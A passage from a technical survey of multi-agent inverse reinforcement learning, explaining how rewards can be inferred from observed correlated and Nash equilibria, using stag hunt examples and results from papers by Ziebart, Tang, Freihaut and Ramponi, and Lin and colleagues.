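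There is good reason to doubt this, because a multiplier measures how strongly a constraint limits entropy, not how much a player cares about something. In the stag hunt, the multiplier on payoff is 0.17 for the switch from stag to hare and zero for the switch from hare to stag, although the players care about payoff equally in both cases. The second multiplier is zero because players who hear "hare" already strictly prefer to hunt hare. With several features, the average would depend on which deviations players were nearly indifferent about.

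To recover the rewards themselves, an analyst can fix the behaviour at what was observed and find all the reward weights under which no player regrets it. These conditions are linear in the weights, so *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, 2013) uses a linear program to compute the feasible set for each player. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) also looks for the games that fit observed correlated equilibria, and makes no assumption about which equilibrium the players select.

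In a game with two players and two actions each, it is possible to see exactly how much this reveals. Player 1's choices in the stag hunt depend on how much she gains by matching a stag hunter, which is $4-3=1$, and how much she gains by matching a hare hunter, which is $2-0=2$. Only the ratio of the two matters, because multiplying all her payoffs by ten wouldn't change what she does in equilibrium. Call the ratio $\alpha$, with a true value of one half. If all four outcomes occur and the players match more often than they would by independent choice, her two equilibrium conditions become

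$$\frac{p_{SH}}{p_{SS}}\ \le\ \alpha\ \le\ \frac{p_{HH}}{p_{HS}}.$$

Under the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, unlimited data would place $\alpha$ between 0.5 and about 1.41. If the players use the shared coin, they never mismatch, so both limits disappear and any positive ratio fits. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about how much they prefer venison. Under the mixed Nash equilibrium, both limits equal one half, so the data determine the ratio exactly.

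Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, object that linear programs of this kind only impose the equilibrium conditions on the observed frequencies, without a statistical model of how the data arose. The correlated equilibria of a two-by-two coordination game form a shape with five corners, whose positions depend only on $\alpha$ and the corresponding ratio for player 2. In the stag hunt, the corners are both hunting stag, both hunting hare, the mixed Nash equilibrium and two distributions in which only one kind of mismatch occurs. Their estimator searches for the payoffs and mixture of corners that make the data most likely.

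This handles sampling noise in a principled way, but it can't narrow a range that would remain even with unlimited data. With the shared coin, an equal mixture of the two matching corners fits the data perfectly for every value of $\alpha$.

Real observations are usually too noisy to be an exact equilibrium under any reasonable reward. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) handles this by choosing the utilities that minimise total regret, the sum of what each player could have gained by deviating alone from the observed play. The paper shows that this total is convex and that computing it only requires finding each player's best response separately. In simulations of competing firms choosing how much to produce across a network of markets, the method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an established alternative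 gave degenerate estimates. Waugh and colleagues use regret to constrain a prediction, whereas this method uses it to choose a reward. The zero reward is therefore a problem again, because nobody can gain by deviating under it, and the analyst has to exclude it by fixing a scale or part of the payoffs in advance.

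## Correlated equilibrium in sequential games

In a one-shot game, a player's deviation changes only that player's action, so an analyst can calculate what the player would have gained by it. In a Markov game, a deviation can also change the next state and therefore the rest of the game. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) extends the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium to this setting. It addresses what an analyst should predict when she knows the rewards and the dynamics, but knows nothing about the agents' play except that it is some correlated equilibrium.

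### Entropy and regret over several steps

Maximising causal entropy avoids two problems that arise from treating the whole game as one large one-shot game and maximising entropy over complete histories. Maximising the joint entropy of states and actions would produce the same risk-seeking predictions as in the single-agent case. Maximising the entropy of the actions given the full sequence of states avoids that, but it lets predicted actions depend on later states, such as the next day's weather, that the players did not yet know.

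The equilibrium conditions apply separately at every state and time. Let $Q_{i,t}(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ and follow the device's recommendations afterwards. For every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$, the profile $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_t(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,\big[Q_{i,t}(s,a_i',a_{-i})-Q_{i,t}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le 0.$$

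The condition for a correlated equilibrium in a sequential game is the one-shot condition with expected returns in place of payoffs. The recommendations must form an equilibrium even in states that the agents never reach when they all obey.

$Q$ depends on later play, which is also unknown, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. Ziebart and colleagues show that the problem becomes convex if the unknowns are the probabilities of entire action sequences, but the number of unknowns then grows exponentially with the length of the game. A game with three agents, two actions each, two states and ten steps would have about a trillion unknowns.

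### Solving backwards from the last step

It is much cheaper to start at the end. At the last step there is no later play, so $Q$ is just the reward, and the analyst finds the one-shot maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium in each state. This gives each agent's expected return from that state and the entropy of play there. Both numbers then enter the problem one step earlier, whose solution has the form

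$$\pi_t(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{later entropy}\mid s,a]-\sum_\delta\mu_\delta\,G_\delta(s,a)\Big),\qquad \mu_\delta\ge0,$$

where $G_\delta(s,a)$ is the gain in $Q$ from deviation $\delta$. The dual problem adjusts the multipliers as in the one-shot case. The procedure resembles value iteration, the standard method for solving a Markov decision process by working backwards, except that it solves a small convex problem at each state where value iteration takes a maximum. In the game with a trillion unknowns, there are 20 such problems with eight unknowns each.

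The solution is also unique. Once later play is fixed, the constraints at each state are linear and the objective is strictly concave, so only one distribution maximises it. That distribution determines the returns and entropies used at the previous step, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total reward doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because several strategy profiles can give the agents the same rewards.

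Suppose two hunters play the stag hunt, and play it again the next day only if both hunted stag. On the second day they play the one-shot solution, which is worth 2.55 to each and has an entropy of 1.34. Hunting stag together on the first day is therefore worth 6.55 to each. In the first-day solution, there is a 57% chance that both hunt stag, compared with 37% in the one-shot game.

The increase comes from the entropy term, not from the hunters' interest in a second day. Without that term the prediction would be about 26%. Incentives only limit which distributions are allowed, and within those limits the method gives more probability to histories that leave more choices for later.

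### Predicting one equilibrium from another

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games, 100 with three agents and 100 with four. Each game had two states, two actions per agent and a horizon of ten steps. For each game, they computed the maximum causal entropy profile and six other correlated equilibria, each selected by an earlier kind of rule, and measured how well each profile predicted the first joint action under the others. The table gives the average log-loss in bits, where lower is better.

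| Rule for selecting the equilibrium | Three agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.974 | 3.483 |
| Highest total reward | 2.578 | 5.636 |
| Best for agent 1 | 2.544 | 5.415 |
| Best for agent 2 | 2.833 | 5.926 |
| Worst for agent 1 | 2.626 | 4.340 |
| Worst for agent 2 | 2.521 | 4.175 |
| Largest lead of agent 1 over agent 2 | 2.657 | 5.356 |

A uniform guess would score 3 bits with three agents and 4 bits with four, so with four agents every rival did worse than guessing. The rivals also gave zero probability to some joint actions that occurred, up to 15% of the time with three agents and 18% with four. Log-loss is infinite in those cases, so leaving them out of the averages favours the rivals. On the other hand, the rivals were also scored on predicting the maximum-entropy profile, which is hard to predict by design, while that profile was not scored on predicting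 itself. Removing it as a target lowers the best rival's average to about 2.37 bits with three agents and 4.08 with four, but the ranking stays the same.

Some other predictors did better on particular targets. For example, the equilibrium that is best for agent 1 was a good predictor of the one that maximises agent 1's lead. The experiment supports the maximum-entropy profile as a cautious prediction, but all the targets were computed equilibria, so it doesn't show whether real agents play anything like that profile.

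### What an inverse version would need

All of this work solves the forward problem of predicting play from known rewards. Ziebart and colleagues left unknown rewards to future work. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) applies causal entropy both to inferring a decision-maker's goals and to computing equilibria in sequential games, but as separate applications.

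An inverse version would replace the known rewards with weighted features, $\theta\cdot\phi_i(s,a)$. The regret for a deviation is then the dot product of $\theta$ and the change in expected feature totals over the rest of the game. As in the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope of the previous section, the analyst could require predicted regret to be no larger than demonstrated regret under every $\theta$. But the predicted feature totals depend on later predicted play, so the products of unknowns return. Working backwards no longer removes them so easily, because the same weights must fit every step at once.

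A more basic difficulty is that calculating demonstrated regret requires knowing what would have happened after a deviation, including how the other agents would have played in the states it leads to. The data don't contain this information if the demonstrators never visited those states.

### Equal value, unequal regret

Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show how much damage this can do. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions to a group of agents by copying an expert mediator. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when everyone follows policy $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\delta)$ its return when it alone applies deviation $\delta$. The value gap between the learned policy $\sigma$ and the expert policy $\sigma_E$ is the largest loss to any agent if everyone obeys:

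$$\max_i\,[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)].$$

The regret gap compares the agents' incentives to disobey:

$$\max_{i,\delta}\,[J_i(\sigma,\delta)-J_i(\sigma)]\;-\;\max_{i,\delta}\,[J_i(\sigma_E,\delta)-J_i(\sigma_E)].$$

For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal, because deviating means switching to another policy in an environment that doesn't react. With several agents, the learned policy can match the expert policy exactly in every state the experts visit, which makes the value gap zero under any rewards. Its regret gap can still grow in proportion to the length of the game.

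A variant of the stag hunt shows how. Two hunters play for ten days. The first time either hunts hare, they move to a second valley for the remaining days. Payoffs there are the same except that hunting hare while the other hunts stag pays 6 instead of 3. The expert mediator recommends stag in the first valley and hare in the second. This is an equilibrium. A player who obeys earns 40, while one who always hunts hare earns 3 on the first day and 2 on each of the other nine, for a total of 21.

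The demonstrations contain ten days of stag hunting and never show the second valley. Suppose the learned policy recommends stag there too. If both players obey, each earns 40 as before, so the value gap is zero. But a player who always hunts hare now earns 3 on the first day and 6 on each of the other nine, for a total of 57, while the partner earns nothing. The regret is 17, and each extra day adds 2 to it.

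Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

$$\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\delta)-J_i(\sigma_E,\delta)}_{57-21\,=\,36}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\delta)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{21-40\,=\,-19}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{40-40\,=\,0}.$$

Matching the demonstrations makes the last part zero but does not affect the first, which depends on what the expert mediator would have recommended in the second valley.

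In their own construction, both players receive the same reward. Player 1 can deviate into a state that the demonstrations never visit. The expert recommendations in that state prevent either player from reaching a rewarding path alone, but the learned recommendations differ, so player 1 can reach it alone and gain $H-2$ over $H$ steps. Player 2 gains as well, so the deviation harms no one. This game shows that the learned policy isn't an equilibrium, but the hunting example is closer to what a user of such a policy would worry about.

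Low regret doesn't guarantee equal value either. In the original game, all-stag and all-hare are both equilibria, but their values differ. Tang and colleagues prove that a zero regret gap implies a zero value gap only if the regret gap is zero under every possible reward function and for every possible deviation.

An analyst could work backwards to find an equilibrium in the second valley if its rewards were known, but demonstrations that never enter the valley barely constrain those rewards.

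### Coverage and queries

One fix is to assume that the experts visit every state at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. With unlimited data, a learner can then recover what they do in every state. With limited data the guarantee can be weak, because a small average error may be concentrated in a rare state. If a policy is wrong 1% of the time on average and some state makes up 2% of the demonstrations, the policy could be wrong half the time in that state. For behavioural cloning, which copies the experts' choices in each state, Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap by a multiple of $\epsilon uH/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the average error and $u$ bounds the loss from a single wrong action.

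Inverse reinforcement learning with access to the environment gets the same bound, even though such access improves the guarantee with a single agent. By practising in the environment, the learner can find out where a deviation leads but not how the experts would have responded to it.

Their first algorithm, MALICE, removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to errors in states that a deviation would lead agents to visit often. Their second, BLADES, drops the coverage assumption and asks the expert what to do in the states that deviations reach. Both loop over every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Equilibria from Data*).

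Freihaut and colleagues give the first estimates of how much expert data it takes to learn a Nash equilibrium, mainly for two-player zero-sum games. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner who knew the dynamics could steer back towards familiar states. Freihaut and colleagues also construct a game where this is impossible, and show that no algorithm restricted to recorded play can find an equilibrium in it, even with known dynamics and unlimited data.

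Earlier work left open whether data covering every state that a best response to the experts could reach would be enough to learn an equilibrium. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show that it wouldn't. Player 2 chooses between a safe state worth 0 and a contest that player 1 wins on average when playing well. Player 2 never enters the contest against an expert, so the data don't show how player 1 should play it. If player 1 has learned from those data, player 2 may do better by entering. The data therefore have to cover moves that would be bad choices against the experts but profitable against a player who imitates them imperfectly.

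Coverage is no longer an obstacle if the learner can query an expert. The new algorithm, MAIL-WARM, keeps one player on the expert policy while the other explores, records the expert's choices, and then applies behavioural cloning to those records. It needs no best-response solver, and its number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target error $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^8$ for the earlier paper's solver-free algorithm. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many queries instead of 256. On a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal, behavioural cloning from recorded play stayed exploitable however much data it had, while both query-based methods improved steadily.

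Experts who can answer questions at any state are rare, so it is useful to know when recorded play is enough. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identify one case, where each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. An agent's most profitable deviation from the learned policies is then to play its expert policy, which mostly stays in states the data cover. They extend the result to games where a small change in the others' policies can only slightly change an agent's best response. Neither condition holds in the hunting example, where changing the recommendation in the second valley makes it profitable to go there.

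Another way to fill the gap is to generalise from similar states. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study games in which rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They prove that the data only need to cover the relevant features, which can be much easier than covering the states. But the features have to capture the differences that matter for play. The policy that recommends stag in the second valley also generalises, but from a state that looks similar and has different payoffs. For the neural-network version of their method, they went back to querying the expert, and it clearly outperformed behavioural cloning on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

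## Which rewards fit an observed Nash equilibrium

Suppose an analyst knows from observation the agents' policies in every state, and also knows that these policies form a Nash equilibrium. The feasible reward set contains all rewards under which those policies form an equilibrium. This set is usually very large, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

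### Counting the constraints

Take a one-shot game with two players in which the analyst always sees the same pair of actions, $(a_1^*,a_2^*)$. Player 1 can't gain by deviating if

$$R_1(a_1^*,a_2^*)\ \ge\ R_1(a_1,a_2^*)\qquad\text{for every other action }a_1.$$

If player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$, player 1's payoff table has $mn$ entries. The equilibrium gives $m-1$ inequalities, which involve only the $m$ entries where player 2 takes his observed action. The other $m(n-1)$ entries could be anything. With more players, the proportion of free entries grows quickly. In the routing game with seven drivers, if each driver always takes the same route, three inequalities constrain only four of a driver's 16,384 payoffs.

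If we see both players in a stag hunt choose stag, we can infer that player 1 gets at least as much from stag as from hare when her partner hunts stag, but we learn nothing about her payoffs when her partner hunts hare. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a stag hunt to show how different the feasible games can be. The last two columns below are the paper's examples, and both fit the observation as well as the true payoffs do.

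| Player 1, player 2 | True stag hunt | Stag always better | Anti-coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the "stag always better" game, both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In the anti-coordination game, both players do very badly if they both hunt hare, and there are two new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. These differences matter when a player's partner changes. If someone who always hunts hare replaces player 2, player 1 will switch to hare under her true payoffs, but would keep hunting stag under the payoffs of either other game.

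A mixed equilibrium involves more of the table. An action that a player sometimes takes must be exactly as good as the player's other chosen actions, so some inequalities become equations. If both players hunt stag two times in three, player 1's payoffs have to satisfy

$$2\,[R_1(S,S)-R_1(H,S)]=R_1(H,H)-R_1(S,H),$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for stag and hare and player 1's action comes first. All four payoffs now appear, but there is still only one equation. The true payoffs satisfy it, with 2 on each side. So do payoffs of 3 for stag against stag, 4 for hare against stag, 2 for stag against hare and 0 for hare against hare, which put −2 on each side. Under those payoffs player 1 always wants to do the opposite of her partner. The frequencies show how large one incentive is relative to the other, but they don't show whether the players want to match. It is also player 2's frequencies that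 enter player 1's equation. Her own frequencies matter only because they show that she uses both actions.

### The formula for Markov games

When there are several states, the analyst can use the observed policies to write each agent's reward in terms of its value function. Let $V_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ when everyone follows the observed policies, and let $A_i(s,a)$ be the amount by which joint action $a$ falls short of this if everyone returns to those policies afterwards. By the definition of $Q$,

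$$r_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\mid s,a]-A_i(s,a).$$

For a pure equilibrium, $A_i$ is zero when every agent takes its observed action. It must be at least zero when agent $i$ alone deviates, since otherwise agent $i$ would gain by deviating. When any other agent deviates, $A_i$ can take any value. These conditions are also sufficient because, with the others' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where a policy that no single-step change can improve is optimal.

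Freihaut and Ramponi state a similar result, but their printed lemma is too restrictive. It multiplies $A_i$ by an indicator that equals 1 only when agent $i$ departs and all the others follow the equilibrium, and 0 otherwise. So when another agent departs, the last term disappears and $V_i$ alone determines the reward. In the one-shot stag hunt there is no later state, and the lemma would require

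$$R_1(S,H)=R_1(H,H)=R_1(S,S).$$

The true payoffs are 0, 2 and 4, so the lemma excludes the true game. It also excludes both example games in the table, which the paper presents as feasible. The lemma's formula produces feasible rewards but leaves out most of them. The proof that every feasible reward fits the formula sets $A_i=V_i-Q_i$ everywhere, which doesn't work where the indicator has removed $A_i$. The paper's definition and examples are correct, and restricting the sign of $A_i$ only where agent $i$ deviates alone would repair the lemma.

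### Changes that leave every equilibrium in place

The part of the formula containing $V_i$ has the form of potential-based shaping, with $\Phi_i=-V_i$. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on generating shaping rewards automatically, credits Devlin and Kudenko (2011) with showing that shaping preserves Nash equilibria as well as a single agent's optimal policies.

As with a single agent, shaping changes agent $i$'s return from state $s$ by $-\Phi_i(s)$ whatever anyone does afterwards, so the gain from any deviation stays the same. Each agent can have its own $\Phi_i$, and *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the equilibria stay the same however many of the agents use shaping. Conversely, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that if an extra reward for transitions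 between states isn't potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

In a game, though, agents who learn from a shaped reward may settle on a different equilibrium. *SAT-MARL* (2020) summarises earlier research as showing that shaping preserves Nash equilibria but can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the potential function. So an analyst might recover a reward with exactly the right equilibria, train simulated agents on it, and still make a bad prediction. The guarantee that shaping preserves equilibria also requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the learners. *SAT-MARL* used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for most of the learners, and reports that the mismatch had a negligible effect in its experiments.

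Shaping isn't the only change that equilibrium play can't reveal. In a one-shot game, player 1's incentives stay the same if her payoff changes by an amount that depends only on what player 2 does. Suppose she gets an extra 10 whenever player 2 hunts hare. Her payoffs against a hare hunter rise from 0 and 2 to 10 and 12, and the gain from choosing one action over the other is still 2. Every Nash equilibrium survives. But she would now much prefer both players to hunt hare, which gives her 12, over both hunting stag, which gives her 4. Even if the analyst saw all three equilibria, she couldn't tell which of them player 1 likes best. (Over several steps the extra payment can affect behaviour, because player 1 may be able to steer the game towards states in which player 2 hunts hare.)

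Like a correlated equilibrium, an observed Nash equilibrium does not determine the scale of each agent's reward, so it gives no basis for treating the sum of the agents' rewards as their total welfare.

### When equilibria have different values

A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so researchers can judge a policy learned from demonstrations by how much return it loses. The equilibria of a game can differ in value, as all-stag and all-hare do in the stag hunt, and Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the single-agent measures don't apply to games.

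They argue that the single-agent feasible set contains degenerate rewards but preserves the meaning of the problem, whereas the multi-agent set allows strategic behaviour that the original game doesn't contain. This contrast makes single-agent inference sound safer than it is. The zero reward is also feasible for a single agent, and most of the policies it makes optimal would do badly under the true reward. A game adds the problem of choosing between equilibria, which remains even when the rewards are known.

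They measure success by the Nash imitation gap, which is the largest regret of any agent in the true game when everyone follows the joint policy obtained from the inferred rewards. Demonstrators at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this gap equals the regret gap of Tang and colleagues. It is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Suppose the analyst infers the anti-coordination game from the table, solves it, and arrives at the equilibrium in which player 1 hunts stag and player 2 hunts hare. In the true game player 1 would gain 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 1, so the gap is 2. If she instead arrives at both hunting hare, the gap is zero even though the demonstrators hunted stag, because both hunting hare is also an equilibrium of the true game.

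They also bound how much data it takes to estimate the feasible set for a pure equilibrium. They assume access to a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action, and they sample all of these equally often. An algorithm succeeds if every truly feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set with a gap of at most $\epsilon$, and the reverse also holds. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes

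$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many samples, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 takes about 18 times as many. The product over agents grows exponentially with their number.

The proof relies on the lemma that excludes too many rewards, but the bound probably still holds once the lemma is corrected. The proof pairs each true reward with an estimated one that has the same $V_i$ and $A_i$, and the free entries of $A_i$ can be copied across in the same way. The bound covers the error from not knowing the dynamics and the policies. More samples bring the estimated feasible set closer to the true one, but they don't make the true set smaller.

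The set of feasible rewards would be smaller if they had to support every equilibrium of the original game, which Freihaut and Ramponi propose as a better definition. This would work well in the stag hunt. The equilibrium where both players hunt stag requires $R_1(S,S)\ge R_1(H,S)$, the one where both hunt hare requires $R_1(H,H)\ge R_1(S,H)$, and the mixed equilibrium fixes the ratio of the two differences. Apart from rewards that leave player 1 completely indifferent, such as the zero reward, this leaves only those where she wants to match her partner and has the true ratio of incentives. But an analyst who doesn't know the rewards can't compute the other equilibria, and the agents usually play only one of them. Even with known rewards, computing a single Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game is intractable, as Freihaut and Ramponi note.

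### Choosing one reward with a prior

Many uses require a single reward. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, choose it with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that expresses the analyst's beliefs about the rewards before seeing any play. They study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward vector $r$ describes both players' rewards. These games also avoid much of the trouble with multiple equilibria, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value.

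The prior is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The likelihood is 1 if the observed policies are an equilibrium under $r$ and 0 if they aren't, on the assumption that each reward of interest has a unique equilibrium. The most probable reward is therefore the feasible reward closest to the prior mean, with distance measured according to the covariance:

$$\min_r\ \tfrac12(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

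subject, in every state and for all actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, to

$$\sum_{a_2'}\pi_2(a_2'\mid s)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2')\ \le\ V(s)\ \le\ \sum_{a_1'}\pi_1(a_1'\mid s)\,Q(s,a_1',a_2).$$

The left inequality means that player 1 cannot gain by switching to $a_1$, and the right one means that player 2 cannot lower player 1's return by switching to $a_2$. Since the analyst knows the policies, $Q$ and $V$ are linear functions of $r$, so the problem is a convex quadratic programme that standard software can solve.

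The same procedure can be applied to player 1's payoffs in the stag hunt, which isn't zero-sum, and the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the analyst expects stag with a partner to be worth 2, stag alone 0, and hare 3 whatever the partner does. She then sees both players hunt stag, which is an equilibrium only if $R_1(S,S)\ge R_1(H,S)$. If she treats the four payoffs as independent and equally uncertain, the closest feasible estimate sets both of these payoffs to 2.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. If her prior instead holds that a hare has one value regardless of the partner, her estimate for hare against hare also falls to 2.5. The equilibrium doesn't constrain that payoff, so its estimate changes only because the prior ties it to $R_1(H,S)$.

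The example also shows two weaknesses. When the prior mean isn't feasible, the estimate is always on the edge of the feasible set, where some player is exactly indifferent and the observed play is only barely an equilibrium. If the prior mean is zero for every payoff, the estimate is zero too, because the zero reward is feasible.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game with 800 states, played on a four-by-five grid. Players move, stand still or shoot, and if they land on the same square, the ball may change hands. The analyst knew the players' complete equilibrium policies and how often the ball changed hands, and had to infer the locations of the goals and each player's chance of scoring from each square.

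The experiments combined three prior means with two covariance matrices. The weak mean gives points just for having the ball, the medium one assumes that the goals lie somewhere along the end columns, and the strong one uses their actual locations. One covariance matrix treats all rewards as independent. The other assumes that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position and that all actions other than shooting have the same reward in a given state.

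The first test measured the typical error in the estimated chances of scoring. In the second, a new player used the learned rewards to compute an equilibrium strategy for a changed game, in which the ball changes hands 40% of the time instead of 60%. The new player then faced an opponent who knew the true rewards. The table gives the share of games the new player won, excluding games with no winner.

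| Prior mean | Error, independent | Wins, independent | Error, structured | Wins, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.454 | 0% | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | 0.217 | 37.6% | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | 0.206 | 37.6% | 0.026 | 49.2% |

A player who acted at random won 22.8% of these games, and one who knew the true rewards won 50%. With structured covariance, even the weak mean produced a player who was nearly an even match. With independent rewards, the weak mean produced a player who never won. The weak mean's prior gives points for holding the ball, so this player may have had little reason to shoot.

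These tests do measure transfer, since changing how often the ball changes hands also changes the best strategy. But zero-sum games make transfer unusually easy. A player with the right rewards can compute a strategy that guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, without predicting which equilibrium the opponent will choose. The structured prior also contains a lot of correct information about soccer, and an analyst may not have comparable information in other settings.

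Good results also depended on the players taking the actions whose rewards the analyst wanted to know. When players rarely lose the ball, they prefer to dribble to the goal. If they lose it in 20% of encounters, they can dribble all the way at least 41% of the time, so they never shoot from squares where a shot succeeds 10% or 30% of the time. Their play then barely constrains the estimates for those shots, and Lin and colleagues found that the errors grew.

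### Assuming a particular kind of equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can have different values, so the likelihood depends on how the agents choose among them. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) address this in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* with five methods, each for a different assumption about what the agents play. The analyst has to know which assumption is right because, as Lin et al. point out, the actions alone don't reveal it.

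Under a cooperative strategy, the players maximise the sum of their returns, even if this lowers one player's own return. A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player gets its highest possible payoff in the game. In an adversarial equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, and no player is hurt when the other deviates. The remaining two assumptions are the correlated equilibrium and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value.

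In the stag hunt, the players are in a coordination equilibrium when both hunt stag. Hunting hare together is an adversarial equilibrium, since a hare hunter's payoff rises from 2 to 3 if the partner switches to stag. An analyst who sees both players hunt stag would draw quite different conclusions about player 1 depending on which kind of equilibrium they assume.

| Assumption | What it implies about player 1's payoffs |
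|---|---|
| Any Nash equilibrium | $R_1(S,S)\ge R_1(H,S)$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | $R_1(S,S)$ is at least as high as her other three payoffs |
| Adversarial equilibrium | $R_1(H,S)\le R_1(S,S)\le R_1(S,H)$ |
| Cooperative strategy | Only that $R_1+R_2$ is highest when both hunt stag |

The true payoffs satisfy every row except the adversarial one, which would require a lone stag hunter to do at least as well as one with a partner. An analyst who wrongly assumed an adversarial equilibrium would therefore exclude the true reward, however much data she had. Assuming a cooperative strategy is safer here but reveals little about either player's individual reward, because player 1 could want a hare and still hunt stag for player 2's sake.

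The method uses the same quadratic programme for the cooperative, coordination and adversarial cases, with different linear constraints. Lin and colleagues treat each of these solutions as unique if it exists, but it isn't always. Two drivers who care only about driving on the same side of the road have two coordination equilibria, left and right, so an analyst who knows their rewards still can't predict which side they will choose on a new road.

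There are no known linear conditions that guarantee that an observed correlated or Nash equilibrium is the one with the highest total value. The method therefore requires only that the observed play is an equilibrium, and it chooses rewards with a linear programme. The objective favours rewards under which the observed play has a high total value and the players could gain little by cooperating fully for one step. Without the term for high total value, the zero reward would be optimal again. The objective also adds the two players' rewards together, which is justified only if there is an outside reason to treat their units as comparable.

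They tested four of the methods on two small grid games in which two agents try to reach their goals. For comparison, they ran a 2012 method that assumes only that the agents play some Nash equilibrium, and a single-agent method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The table gives the error in the recovered rewards for one of the games, with the rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1.

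| What the agents played | Matching assumption | Any Nash equilibrium | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The matching assumption did far better each time, but choosing the right equilibrium can explain only part of this. In the last row, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, yet the method that correctly assumes one still has an error of 0.104. Its error is the same in the first row, where the agents follow a cooperative strategy and its assumption is false. The methods also differ in their objectives, and Lin and colleagues say that their own methods use strong prior information and tuned coefficients. The single-agent method did worst in the coordination game, where agents get a reward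 only if they arrive at the same moment. It learns a reward that depends on the state and one agent's own action, so it can't properly represent that condition.

A smaller reward error didn't always mean better play. In the cooperative version of this game, the single-agent method had a smaller reward error than the other comparison method, but the agent using its rewards fell further short of the best total return.

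The fifth method, for adversarial equilibria, was tested on soccer with players who follow a zero-sum equilibrium. Its assumption is also correct here, because Lin and colleagues prove that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide in zero-sum games. With structured priors, players using rewards from the adversarial method and from the earlier zero-sum method won about equally often. A player using rewards learned under the weaker Nash assumption never beat one using the adversarial method, although with some priors neither ever scored. The Nash assumption is also true here, but it omits the fact that neither player's deviations can hurt the other.

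All five methods need the agents' policies in every state. When Lin and colleagues replaced the policies in one randomly chosen state out of 72 with random play, the reward error of the method that assumed the best Nash equilibrium rose from 0 to 0.05. When they did this in 15 states, the error was 0.12, slightly higher than that of the method that assumed any Nash equilibrium but had complete policies.

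### Exact equilibria, approximate equilibria and finite data

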